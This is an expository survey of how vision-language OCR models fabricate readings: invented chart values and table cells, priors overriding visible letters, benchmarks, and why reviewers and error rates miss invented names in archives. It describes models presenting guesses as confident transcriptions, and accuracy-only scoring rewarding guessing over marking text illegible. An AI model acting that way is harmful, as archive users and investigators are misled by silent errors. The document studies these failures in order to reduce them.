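A low chart score does not necessarily mean that a model invents data. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 46.7, compared with 76.3 for the older GPT-5.6 Terra. Several systems scored close to zero because their default settings describe charts without extracting the numbers, an omission that a user will notice.

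When Mistral OCR 4.1 tries to read charts, using its annotation option, it returns more data but also far more false data. The option raised its chart score from 1.2 to 29.8, but it also raised the average number of critical errors per page, across all kinds of content, from 2.02 to 7.13. Scores for text, tables and forms hardly changed, so nearly all of the extra errors probably came from the charts. Not all of these errors are fabrications, because critical errors include wrong digits and values under the wrong label as well as invented categories and series.

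### Filled-in table cells

The values in a table are normally printed, so a model doesn't need to estimate them, but it may invent values for empty cells. Suppose a table lists monthly sales of 120 for January, 130 for February and 150 for April, and the cell for March is empty. The correct transcription leaves it empty. A model might write 140, which fits the pattern and is what most people would guess, but the shop may have been closed in March.

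If a coffee stain covers the March figure instead, the table does have a value, and the model should mark it as illegible. Writing 140 in both cases hides the difference between a month with no figure and one with an illegible figure. It also makes sales look steadier than the evidence supports. Even if the model could work out the missing 140 from a printed total of 540, the result would be a calculation rather than a reading.

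Filling in missing table cells can be a legitimate task. *Auto-Fill* (2026) cites earlier findings that up to 45% of real-world tables have missing cells, and trains models to predict their contents. In one example, a candidate's missing share of the vote is 100% minus the shares of all the others. Unlike a user who asks for missing cells to be filled, someone who asks for a transcription doesn't know which cells the model has filled.

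Doulcet and colleagues call invented entries in empty cells "a typical hallucination on sparse tables". Their scoring policy classes such an entry as a critical error, which should lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100. The minimum deduction for losing a printed value is smaller, at 5 points, because the gap remains visible. Writing a dash in an empty cell carries no penalty. The policy treats invented rows, such as one labelled "Other" with believable numbers, in the same way as invented cells. Models can also invent whole tables. On one page of text, Mistral OCR 4.1 with its annotation option added a table of percentages that was not in the document.

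A model can also get a table wrong without inventing any numbers. If it skips an empty cell in a row, every later value moves one column to the left, and February's figures may end up under January. This is another critical error under the policy. A check that only looked for numbers missing from the image would not catch it, because every number is in the image.

It is less clear how often current models fill empty cells, because the benchmark's published results do not count these errors separately. The nearest measure is a set of 100 blank public forms, which tests whether a system keeps the empty fields without inventing values for them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.2, Gemini 4 Argon 93.3 and GPT-6.1 Terra 88.7, but these scores also reflect other errors, such as missing captions. One critical error should lower a form's score by at least 10 points. Claude lost about 7 points on average,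 so it could have invented no values, or one on as many as two thirds of the forms.

Blank forms are also an easy case in one respect, because they have no neighbouring values to copy or continue. *TableVista* (2026) describes an error in a full table that may have come from a neighbouring value. In a simulated photograph, GPT-5.4 had to find which of two groups had the lower predicted probability. The values were 15.2 for men and 11.8 for women, but the model read the women's figure as 15.8. It therefore chose the men and gave a final answer of 16.3 instead of 22.9.

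*TableVista* attributes the error to an expectation that neighbouring cells will hold similar values, which led the model to read the 11.8 as closer to the 15.2. That is plausible, but the model may simply have misread a blurred 1 as a 5. Changing the men's figure to 11.2 and leaving the women's cell unchanged would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model then read 11.8 correctly, the neighbouring cell would be the likely cause.

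## Why models guess when the visual evidence is weak

One account covers most fabricated readings of smudged receipts, misspelled signs and empty table cells. When the image provides little information, the model's expectations about the text determine its answer. The model writes that answer instead of leaving a gap because its training did not reward leaving gaps. The evidence for these steps varies in strength, and it is still unclear whether the vision encoder loses the visual detail or the language model fails to use it.

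### Three readings worked through

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a text, given an image:

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) × p(text)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the text explains the image, and the second is the language prior.

Suppose a stain covers the fourth letter of "inv_ice". The stain looks the same whichever letter is under it, so the image is no help in choosing among the 26 candidates. But if "invoice" is 10,000 times as common as each of the 25 other strings, its probability is 10,000 ÷ 10,025, or 99.8%. A model that guesses from these prior frequencies will almost always be right, so leaving the stain unmentioned does the reader little harm.

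Now suppose the blurred character is a digit in an amount and could be a 3 or an 8. The two digits are about equally common in that place, so the prior is nearly flat and a guess is wrong about half the time. If the pixels favour the 8 by 3 to 2, guessing 8 is still wrong 40% of the time. With two such digits at even odds, the whole amount is right only a quarter of the time.

In the third case, the prior outweighs the evidence in the image. The pixels of a blurred sign fit "MMOTEL" 20 times as well as "MOTEL", but "MOTEL" is 10,000 times as common. The odds are 10,000 ÷ 20, or 500 to 1 for "MOTEL", so a model that picks the likeliest text writes the word that fits the pixels less well. This is sensible on ordinary signs, since 500 of every 501 with that blur would read "MOTEL". It fails on a test set in which researchers have altered half the signs, because the two spellings are equally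 common there and the model still uses the prior it learned from ordinary text.

On a sharp sign, the extra M in "MMOTEL" should provide evidence of far more than 10,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior odds favoring "MOTEL". Yet VLMs have misread "MMOTEL" in unblurred images. Two faults could produce this same error. The encoder may lose detail, so that only weak evidence reaches the language model, or the language model may receive strong evidence and give it too little weight. For example, if evidence of 1,000,000 to 1 counts for only its square root, 1,000 to 1, then prior odds of 10,000 to 1 still favor "MOTEL" by 10 to 1.

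A VLM learns to predict each token from the image and the earlier text, and good predictions require something close to the result of this multiplication, even though the model does not carry it out explicitly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard pretraining pushes a language model towards calibration, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 50% are right about half the time. A calibrated VLM would give the 3 and the 8 about 50% each. Its probabilities would then reflect the doubt, but the transcription shows only the digit that the software picked. Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

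### Removing what a model can expect

If a model reads partly by predicting likely text, its accuracy should fall when the text is unpredictable. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this on DeepSeek-OCR, which can compress a page into as few as 64 visual tokens. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images, then made matching pages of random "words" of two to ten letters in mixed upper and lower case. The table gives each system's precision, roughly the percentage of its output that was correct.

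| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny mode | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small mode | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base mode | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | 94.4 | 89.5 |

Tiny, the most compressed of the three DeepSeek modes, lost the most, at 68 points, while the pipeline lost 5. VLMs differed a good deal, and MonkeyOCR-3B lost only 17 points, so a VLM does not have to depend heavily on familiar text.

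Milder changes produced a similar pattern. When Liang and colleagues replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker", precision fell by 11 points in Tiny mode and by less than one in Base mode. When they swapped two letters in a tenth of the words, precision fell by 10 points in Tiny mode and 4 in Base mode. If precision is measured per word, a model that got every altered word wrong would lose about 10 points.

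The errors suggest that the language prior is influencing the readings. The scrambled word "Ayreadl" was read as "already", and "eepetadr" as "expected", a real word that matches neither the printed letters nor the original "repeated". Even random strings became more pronounceable. For example, "pWxZCks" was read as "piwZckus", with two added vowels.

Liang and colleagues also put increasingly long passages of a story through the model, so that the same number of visual tokens represented more text. With 2,500 tokens of text, Base mode got most of the opening right but turned "Xingfu Road" into "Yingxiu Road". With 3,000, it wrote "Kingfisher Road" and began the sentence with an invented remark about the growth of the Internet. With 8,000, it produced a fluent sentence about an image placeholder, unrelated to the story. An unfamiliar street name is among the first details to go wrong because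 the rest of the sentence gives almost no clue to it, as with the blurred digit.

Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". Tiny mode got 88% of ordinary text right, and using context to choose between readings that the image leaves open is legitimate. The 68-point drop measures how much the model depends on predictable text, not how much of its ordinary output lacks support in the image.

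### Are random letters simply harder?

A more serious objection is that random letters are harder for the encoder to represent. A letter chosen at random from the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters carries log₂ 52, or about 5.7, bits. Estimates for ordinary English are closer to one bit per letter, because context makes most letters predictable. An encoder trained on ordinary pages might therefore fit a page of English into 64 tokens but not a page of random letters, and the detail would be lost before the language model wrote anything. Mixed case is also harder to read because "c" and "C", or "o" and "O", differ only in size.

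PaddleOCR-v5's 89.5% shows that the random pages were legible, but that model reads one line at a time and doesn't have to compress a page into 64 tokens. The first version of the study by Lee and colleagues has a more telling result. Qwen3-VL-235B lost more accuracy on scrambled words than on random strings, even though the random strings looked less like real words.

In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly by comparing coherent texts with versions whose characters were shuffled. Both versions contain the same letters, so the letters are equally easy to see. At full resolution, their small VLM read 99.7% of the shuffled text correctly. An encoder can evidently represent such text, and a language model can write it, if the image has enough detail.

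Liu and colleagues then lowered the input resolution in steps from 1,288 to 448. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the accuracy gap between coherent and shuffled text widened from 3.6 to 31.0 points. Bayes' rule predicts this, since context should matter more as the pixels become less informative. They treat the gap as only a rough measure of dependence on context, because shuffled text differs from anything in the training data and breaks into more tokens. A ceiling effect would also cause some widening in any case, because scores on two texts cannot differ by much when accuracy is near 100%, even if one text is harder.

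A one-letter change avoids most of these problems because it barely alters the amount of information on the page. CHAOS-Bench, introduced with HunyuanOCR-1.5 in 2026, contains 500 images of academic pages in which a few words each have one character changed. Liu and colleagues report that GLM-OCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and DeepSeek-OCR 2 each reproduced only about 6% of the changed words. The best score was 17.9%, for a version of MonkeyOCRv2.

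These rates are much lower than those on the English pages of Lee and colleagues, where every system got about nine in ten scrambled words right or better. The kind of edit probably explains much of the difference. Changing one letter leaves enough of a word to suggest its usual spelling, while scrambling a long word leaves little trace of it. Academic pages also have small, dense type, and when the new letter resembles the old one, a model that simply misreads it gives the same output as a model that replaces it with the expected letter. CHAOS-Bench therefore addresses the complaint about random strings, but its results cannot show how many failures come from expectation alone.

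### Familiar passages and long outputs

A model's prior is stronger for familiar text. In *PAR*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) built GlitchText to test whether models recite well-known passages instead of reading them. The dataset contains familiar texts with deliberate errors, shown on a plain background.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose VLM, on the dataset. Averaged over English and Chinese, the model reproduced 76% of the planted errors, restored 15% to the original and lost the rest in other ways. The same model reproduced only 4% of the changed words in CHAOS-Bench. A famous passage ought to be easier to predict than an academic paper, but familiarity cannot be the main reason for the low scores there. Dense type, which weakens the evidence for each letter,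 and the choice of edits seem more likely.

Yao and colleagues also found that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer. This is plausible because each new word adds context that makes the next one easier to predict, and also adds a text token that competes with the visual tokens for attention. Relying less on the image is not necessarily a fault, but it becomes one when the image shows text that the context doesn't predict, such as a misprint in a familiar poem.

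Output length also tends to vary with position on the page, because the last words a model writes usually come from the bottom. To separate the two, a researcher could print the same paragraph at the top of one page and the bottom of another, then ask for that paragraph alone in both cases. If the model corrected more errors only after transcribing the rest of the page, output length would be the cause. The researcher could measure the decline word by word using the image gain that Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated for each token of their Ancient Greek transcriptions.

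Yao and colleagues propose PAR, a remedy that changes the calculation while the model runs and requires no training. One part adds structured noise to the numbers that encode token order, presumably to disturb memorised sequences. The other detects words that the model predicts too confidently from language alone and moves attention back to the important parts of the image. Together they reduced the character error rate by 12%, with the clearest benefit in long outputs, though most errors remained. This is better evidence than the attention analysis on TextHalu-Bench, which only correlated attention with errors, because PAR changed the calculation and errors then fell.

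### Why a guess scores better than a gap

Bayes' rule explains which word a model will favour when the image is unclear, but not why it writes a word at all when it could output "illegible". Part of the reason is that ordinary transcriptions contain few gaps for the model to learn from. If developers blur training images to prepare a model for bad scans but keep the complete text as the target, they also train it to write fluent words when the marks are blurred.

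Models also guess because of how they are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by leaving a blank, so guessing never lowers the expected score and raises it whenever p is above zero.

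A penalty of c points for each wrong answer changes this. The expected score for guessing is then

p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, a guess pays above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. The stained "invoice", at 99.8%, passes all three. The digit that could be a 3 or an 8 never does, so under any of these penalties a model has nothing to gain from guessing it.

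Few tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular language-model benchmarks for the 2025 version of their paper, and nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject the version that made fewer errors.

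Character error rate creates the same incentive. If the true character is an 8, writing a 3 counts as one edit, leaving it out also counts as one, and writing the 8 adds none. A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore averages half an edit, compared with one for a gap. Only a guess longer than the missing text can score worse than a blank. Writing "[illegible]" in place of the 8 counts as 11 edits, because it has one wrong character and ten extra ones.

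Developers also use such measures as training rewards. For ordinary documents, Wang and colleagues reward a model more the closer its output is to the true text, measured by edit distance. The model gets no reward for admitting doubt. Guan and colleagues blame this kind of accuracy-focused training for guesses on degraded pages. The best experimental support comes from the KIE-HVQA study, where a model rewarded only on clear characters scored lower on unclear ones than a model that had only imitated examples.

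The theory of Kalai and colleagues concerns questions of fact, so it applies to OCR only by analogy. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that a calibrated model will make errors on facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as a birthday that appears once in the training data, even if those data are free of errors. An invoice number follows no such pattern either, but the image normally supplies it, so the analogy holds only where the image fails to. Scoring is not the only cause of guessing, because a model that has only learned to imitate complete transcriptions would guess even if it were never scored.

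The explanation is slightly different when a model rewrites legible text, because an accuracy score does count "MOTEL" as wrong when the sign reads "MMOTEL". But such words are rare. If one word in 10,000 has an odd spelling, a model that normalises every one of them loses a hundredth of a percentage point, and normalising also helps it read blurred words that are spelled normally. Wang and colleagues gave odd spellings more weight in training by making half of the reward on pages with altered words depend on reproducing those words exactly. After 300 training steps, Qwen3.5-2B reproduced 98% of the altered words on a separate set of their own pages, up from 7%. On CHAOS-Bench, its recall rose from 4% to 51%, and to 60% when a second model also guided the training.

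The training probably worked partly by changing the prior. After thousands of pages on which "wcrsen" might appear in place of "worsen", the odds against such a spelling are no longer 10,000 to 1. The large gap between 98% and 51% fits this explanation, because the pages in the first test had the same kinds of letter substitutions as the training pages.

### Encoder or decoder

When a model reads "appie" as "apple", the encoder may have lost the detail that distinguishes the "i" from the "l" as it turned the image into visual tokens, or the detail may have survived in a form that the language model uses poorly, according to *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026). The first problem calls for a better encoder or more visual tokens, and the second for different training of the language model.

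The activation patching on DocHallu linked fabricated readings to the encoder but could not separate these two faults. Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by pretraining one version of the MonkeyOCRv2 encoder only to support transcription and another to also reconstruct the page's pixels. They froze each encoder's weights and joined it to the same kind of small language model. The table shows accuracy at the lowest resolution, in per cent.

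| Encoder's pretraining | Coherent text | Shuffled text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 84.7 | 55.4 | 29.3 |
| Transcription and reconstruction | 87.4 | 72.1 | 15.3 |

Changing the encoder's training nearly halved the gap. So at low resolution, much of what looks like a language model relying too heavily on context comes from the encoder discarding strokes it could have kept. The new training helped much less on CHAOS-Bench, where it raised the share of changed words that the model reproduced from 12.1% to only 14.7%.

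The encoder alone probably doesn't explain that 14.7%. The same model read 99.7% of shuffled text at full resolution, so its visual tokens can carry individual letters accurately. CHAOS-Bench pages, unlike shuffled ones, give the model a familiar word to output in place of the printed letters, and it usually does so. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two sets of pages came from different tests and weren't matched for type size or kinds of letters.

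The training results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that the language model was not using evidence it had. The rise from 7% to 98% in 300 steps is easier to explain if the visual tokens already encoded the letters than if the encoder learned to represent them in that time. However, they do not say that they froze the encoder, so it may have improved too. PAR is more direct evidence of a fault in the language model because it does not change the encoder's training, but it removed only a modest share of the errors.

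Other researchers have traced how text from an image moves through the language model. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared the activations for ordinary images with those for copies in which the text had been painted out. Interventions had the strongest effect about halfway through the layers in Qwen3-VL, and in the first quarter in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that transcription depends on a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and that these heads overlap with those that models use for copying text in general. These results identify places where information about a legible letter could be lost after the encoder has processed the image, but neither study establishes that fabricated readings begin there.

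A probe could largely settle whether the encoder loses letters or the language model overrides them. A researcher would freeze the encoder and train a small network to name each letter from the visual tokens alone. The training images should contain only random strings, or the probe would learn its own language prior and start correcting words too. The researcher would then run the probe on legible words that the full VLM had changed, such as "MMOTEL" read as "MOTEL". If the probe found both Ms, the evidence had reached the language model, but if it found only one, the encoder had lost the other.

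A successful probe would not show whether the language model could use the information the probe detected. To test this, the researcher could repeat Wang and colleagues' training twice, once with only the encoder frozen and once with only the language model frozen. If recall rose to 98% with the encoder frozen, the original visual tokens were good enough. Running all these tests on the same pages at several resolutions would show the resolution at which one fault replaces the other.

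The existing evidence suggests that the language model causes most of the errors on sharp, full-size pages, and that the encoder causes a larger share as the image gets smaller or there are fewer visual tokens. Fixing either one would not recover a digit hidden by an ink blot, because the image does not contain it. The model has to learn to leave a gap in such cases.

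## Why readers and accuracy scores miss fabricated text

Archives and companies usually check transcriptions by having a person look over the output or by measuring the error rate on sample pages. The argument that fabricated readings pass both checks rests on five claims. The output is fluent, it carries no warning, and reviewers read it without comparing every word with the page. The errors fall on names, dates and amounts, which the surrounding text can rarely confirm or contradict, and average scores barely change when such an error occurs. Some of these claims have much better support than others, and several also apply to older OCR software.

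### The Uruguayan archive

Gardella and colleagues base most of this argument on the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over 3 million pages, mainly from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did to them. The 175 test pages are a subset that Uruguay's national human rights institution cleared for release. The scans are pure black and white, so they lack the shades of grey that would help distinguish faint type from dirt.

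The researchers ran four pipelines, ten OCR-specialised VLMs and three general-purpose VLMs. The archive is too sensitive to send to outside services, so they used only systems that could run on their own computers, which excluded GPT, Claude and Gemini. They told the models that accepted a written prompt to preserve the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent.

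| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General-purpose VLM | 1.72 | 11.17 | 5.01 |
| Qwen 3.6 | General-purpose VLM | 2.01 | 9.19 | 5.54 |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.00 | 8.87 | 11.38 |
| docTR | Pipeline | 5.74 | 10.23 | 25.15 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 6.20 | 22.45 | 16.14 |
| Tesseract | Pipeline | 11.86 | 20.92 | 29.63 |

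In reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 had a mean character error rate more than six times its median. If its typical page had an error rate of about 2%, about 16 pages at 100% could produce that mean. Failures this large are easy to see. Some models skipped large parts of a page, and others repeated the same characters in a loop, often at a long row of dots. Gardella and colleagues call both faults incomplete transcription, and the usual error rates generally reflect them.

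The study describes three other types of failure, which are harder to notice. In one, orthographic normalization, the model corrects the spelling, punctuation or capitals of the original. Surya-OCR did this less than the other VLMs, but it often read unclear words in these Spanish documents as English.

Spurious additions are words that match nothing on the page. Gardella and colleagues show a document patch with no recoverable text, where most of the VLMs wrote plausible words instead of marking it as illegible. Some OCR-specialised models run on a fixed prompt and would not have been asked for "[ilegible]", but models that were asked for it also invented words. Different models wrote different words for the patch, which suggests that the words came from language priors, since a real trace of text should have led them to the same reading. VLMs also added names that were not in the original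 lists, even where the print was clear.

The last type is semantic substitution, in which the model replaces a word with one that changes the meaning. In the examples, it replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another. The sentence stayed grammatical, and in most of the examples the original word was clearly legible.

Gardella and colleagues show examples of each failure but do not count them, so their study shows that VLMs invent names in such documents but not how often. They also did not test readers, so their view that people would find the invented text plausible is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

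### What the error rates leave out

A low character error rate (CER) can hide a serious error. Suppose a page has 2,000 characters and a model changes the surname "Pérez" to "Gómez", which could attach an accusation to the wrong man. Three letters differ, so the CER is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. If another system garbles 100 characters on the same page, its CER is 5%, over 30 times as high, but anyone who opens the file will see the problem.

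Changing one surname on every page would therefore raise a system's CER by only 0.15 percentage points, about half the difference between the medians of Qwen's two modes. At Qwen's best median CER, 1.72%, a page of this length has about 34 wrong characters, roughly as many as eleven changed surnames would produce.

CER also doesn't measure how noticeable an error is. FromThePage, a volunteer transcription platform, points out that reading "Renée" as "Renee" or as "8enée" gives the same CER of 20%. It mentions alternative measures that count a substitution five times as heavily as an insertion or deletion. Such a measure would penalize "Gómez" more heavily, but it would increase the penalty for "8enée" just as much.

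Comparing CER with WER gives some indication of how errors are spread across words. In the Uruguayan archive, docTR and DeepSeek-OCR2 had similar median CERs, but docTR got a much larger share of words wrong. Its errors were probably single characters scattered over many words, while DeepSeek-OCR2's were concentrated in fewer words. One wrong letter often makes a word look misspelled, but several errors in a word may mean that it was replaced by a different word or left out. The two rates can't distinguish replacement from omission.

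Large fabrications do show up in the scores. An invented paragraph of 300 characters would add 15 points to the CER of the 2,000-character page. The scores are weak on short errors with large consequences, which Gardella and colleagues propose scoring separately. Someone would mark the names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the true text, and the test would report how many of them a system got right. To catch the extra names in lists, the test would also have to count the names that a system added.

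### Fluent text without a warning

*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with those of TrOCR, a dedicated text recogniser, after training both on lines of eighteenth-century print. On about 10,000 test lines from old English books, the VLM had a character error rate of 0.60%, compared with 1.05% for TrOCR. But the VLM read "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning, and "Groans of the Britains" as "Gentleman of the Britains". TrOCR misread an index entry, "see Lords", as "see hards". A reader would notice the error in "see hards" but would have no reason to suspect one in "merely enforced".

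The study's counts are less clear than its examples. Both systems often produced real words by mistake, and the share of such errors did not clearly differ between them. VLMs can also make errors that are not fluent and are easy to notice. On real scans of Greek and Arabic editions, Karamolegkou and colleagues saw them make errors that the conventional recognisers did not, such as endless repetition and text in the wrong script.

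Fabricated text can also be convincing because it looks suitably old. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that models transcribing texts in the Civil font, an eighteenth-century Russian typeface, often inserted obsolete characters instead of modernising the texts as expected. Some of these characters were marks that the font did not have. A reader who expects old spelling might take the obsolete characters as signs of a careful transcription.

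The lack of a warning is better established, because ordinary VLM output is plain text. Models can learn to mark doubtful words, but few do so unprompted. FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) says that human transcribers are willing to write "[unclear: possibly Jones?]" and that older software usually produces recognisable gibberish at a difficult word, while a language model fills the place with words that make sense. The Library of Congress' *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?*, guidance updated in July 2026, describes the same behaviour, ranging from a wrong word to entire invented lines. Both organisations report from experience and give no figures.

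Research on machine translation has tested how people react to fluent errors. In a pilot survey, Martindale and Carpuat (2018, *Fluency Over Adequacy*) found that clumsy translations damaged users' trust more than fluent but wrong ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*) showed 452 visitors at a museum in Washington, D.C. short Spanish messages with English translations. One translation turned "I stepped on letters" into "Write letters". Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed both clumsy and wrong translations. Those who knew some Spanish noticed only the clumsy ones, and those who knew none noticed neither.

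Transcription is similar in that a person has to be able to read the original to check it. The Library of Congress says its volunteers probably can't check an AI transcription of handwriting they can't read themselves. The parallel is imperfect because a reader who knows no Spanish can still compare printed Spanish letters one by one.

### How well people check

No controlled experiment appears to have planted fabricated readings in page transcriptions and counted how many of them reviewers caught. *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023) had people correct OCR output in an Indigenous language of Canada, but it aimed to measure how long the work took. The closest experiments are on proofreading and data entry.

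Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 24 younger and 24 older adults to correct passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. They had seven minutes per passage and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors, but only 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" in place of "sun". When bold italics marked the errors, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%.

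The participants in this experiment had no original to compare with the text, like a reviewer who reads a transcription without looking at the scan. For that reviewer, 39% is probably optimistic, because the experiment's errors of meaning contradicted something else in the passage, whereas "Gómez" contradicts nothing unless the name appears again.

Readers also seem to check expected words less carefully. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, 90.91% of participants noticed the misspelling "systim" after "cosmos", where the word was hard to predict, and 86.67% noticed it after "solar". The difference is small but relevant because a language prior favours expected words.

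People do better when they have a specific value to check and the source is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, the type closest to a fabricated reading. They caught about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell and 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

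Workers missed nearly one in five wrong values, even though each had only one number to find. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Asking workers to type in the correct value made them reject fewer statements, both right and wrong, and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Checking VLM transcriptions is harder than the workers' task in one respect, because errors can be much rarer. Four of the last seven statements each worker saw were wrong, so errors were common enough to keep people looking. A good VLM may get hundreds of values right before it invents one, and a reviewer who has found nothing for an hour may start to skim. The experiment did not test this, because its error rate was always high.

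The way people check typed data strongly affects how many errors remain. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) had 195 undergraduates enter 30 data sheets. Some typed everything twice and resolved the differences, some typed it once and checked it by eye, and some did not check it. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the advantage of double entry with 412 students who looked for planted errors. When students using double entry made mistakes, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet.

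Double entry probably works because it makes a person look at every value again. Its expense is the best reason to believe that reviewers of machine transcriptions mostly read them through without fully comparing them with the page. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared machine extraction with a double-entered transcription of two volumes of a directory of American physicians, about 290,000 entries. Manual transcription cost €14.70 per page, while the processing charges for a commercial OCR system and VLM were about €0.03. Even if a full comparison with the page cost only a tenth as much as manual transcription, it would still cost nearly 50 times as much as the machine processing.

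A full check is practical when the software shows small pieces of the image one at a time. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes how reviewers checked 90,000 images for Norway's historical population register. They agreed with one another so often that the project considered one reviewer per image sufficient. But Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when every reviewer has seen the same machine suggestion, because they may all accept the same mistake.

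A company or archive could measure how well its own reviewers catch machine errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes counting the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct values they wrongly change and the doubtful cases they pass on to someone else. Counting accepted errors requires knowing the true values, so the simplest test is to plant errors. Planting equal numbers of misread letters and invented names would also show whether reviewers miss more of the invented names.

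### Names, dates and amounts

Context offers little help with a surname or an invoice number, as with the blurred date in the earlier example. People are also poor at judging numbers by eye. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) cites studies in which they did badly at finding wrong numbers, and warns that someone who looks over a spreadsheet and finds no errors will conclude that it has none. Some amounts have a built-in check, such as a total that should equal the sum of its items, but few names do.

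It is less certain that fabricated readings fall mainly on such details. Gardella and colleagues say that names and dates are more prone to these errors, and Hwang and colleagues found more fabrication in numbers than in words on damaged documents. But models also replace ordinary words. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a study of German patents from 1877 to 1918, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced "Versteinung" (turning to stone) with "Verkoksung" (turning coal into coke). Coking was a common industrial process at the time, so a reader of the finished dataset would have no reason to question the word.

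The strongest evidence against the general worry about fabricated text comes from Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a 2026 article by a historian who also built a transcription tool. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation, when it transcribed 10,060 words of English-language records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The historian found no hallucinations and no errors that changed the meaning, and described most of the mistakes as typos.

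The historian then compared the transcription with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models disagreed in 374 places, covering about 4% of the text. Checking these places against the images exposed 106 of the 139 errors. As in Shafto's experiment, checking is much easier when people know where to look. The other 33 errors were the same in all three transcriptions. About a third of these were spellings the models had corrected, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Double entry relies on two typists rarely making the same mistake, but models with similar language priors sometimes do.

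This is good news for English records in reasonable condition, but the sample is small. A model that invents text once in every 3,350 words would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cases in 10,060 words. The 33 shared errors also included three misread dates or numbers, which a historian studying prices or births might consider more serious than typos. The two results do not contradict each other, because Gemini 3 Pro is stronger than most of the models in the Uruguayan study and the records differ in language and condition.

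### Plausible errors from older software

Pipeline OCR also makes plausible errors, especially in digits. If Tesseract reads 1,380 as 1,880, the result looks as believable as a number invented by a VLM, and a dictionary check would not catch it. Gardella and colleagues acknowledge that docTR's recognition errors can also alter a document's content. Human transcription is an imperfect standard too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to transcribe the German patents more accurately than the project's research assistants did.

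Pipelines give a reader more clues than VLMs do. When a pipeline misreads a number on a bad scan, the garbled words around it give the reader a reason to check the page, in addition to any confidence score. A VLM may put the same wrong digit in a clean sentence.

Whether a reader ends up with more hidden errors also depends on how many errors the system makes:

errors left = errors made × (1 − share caught)

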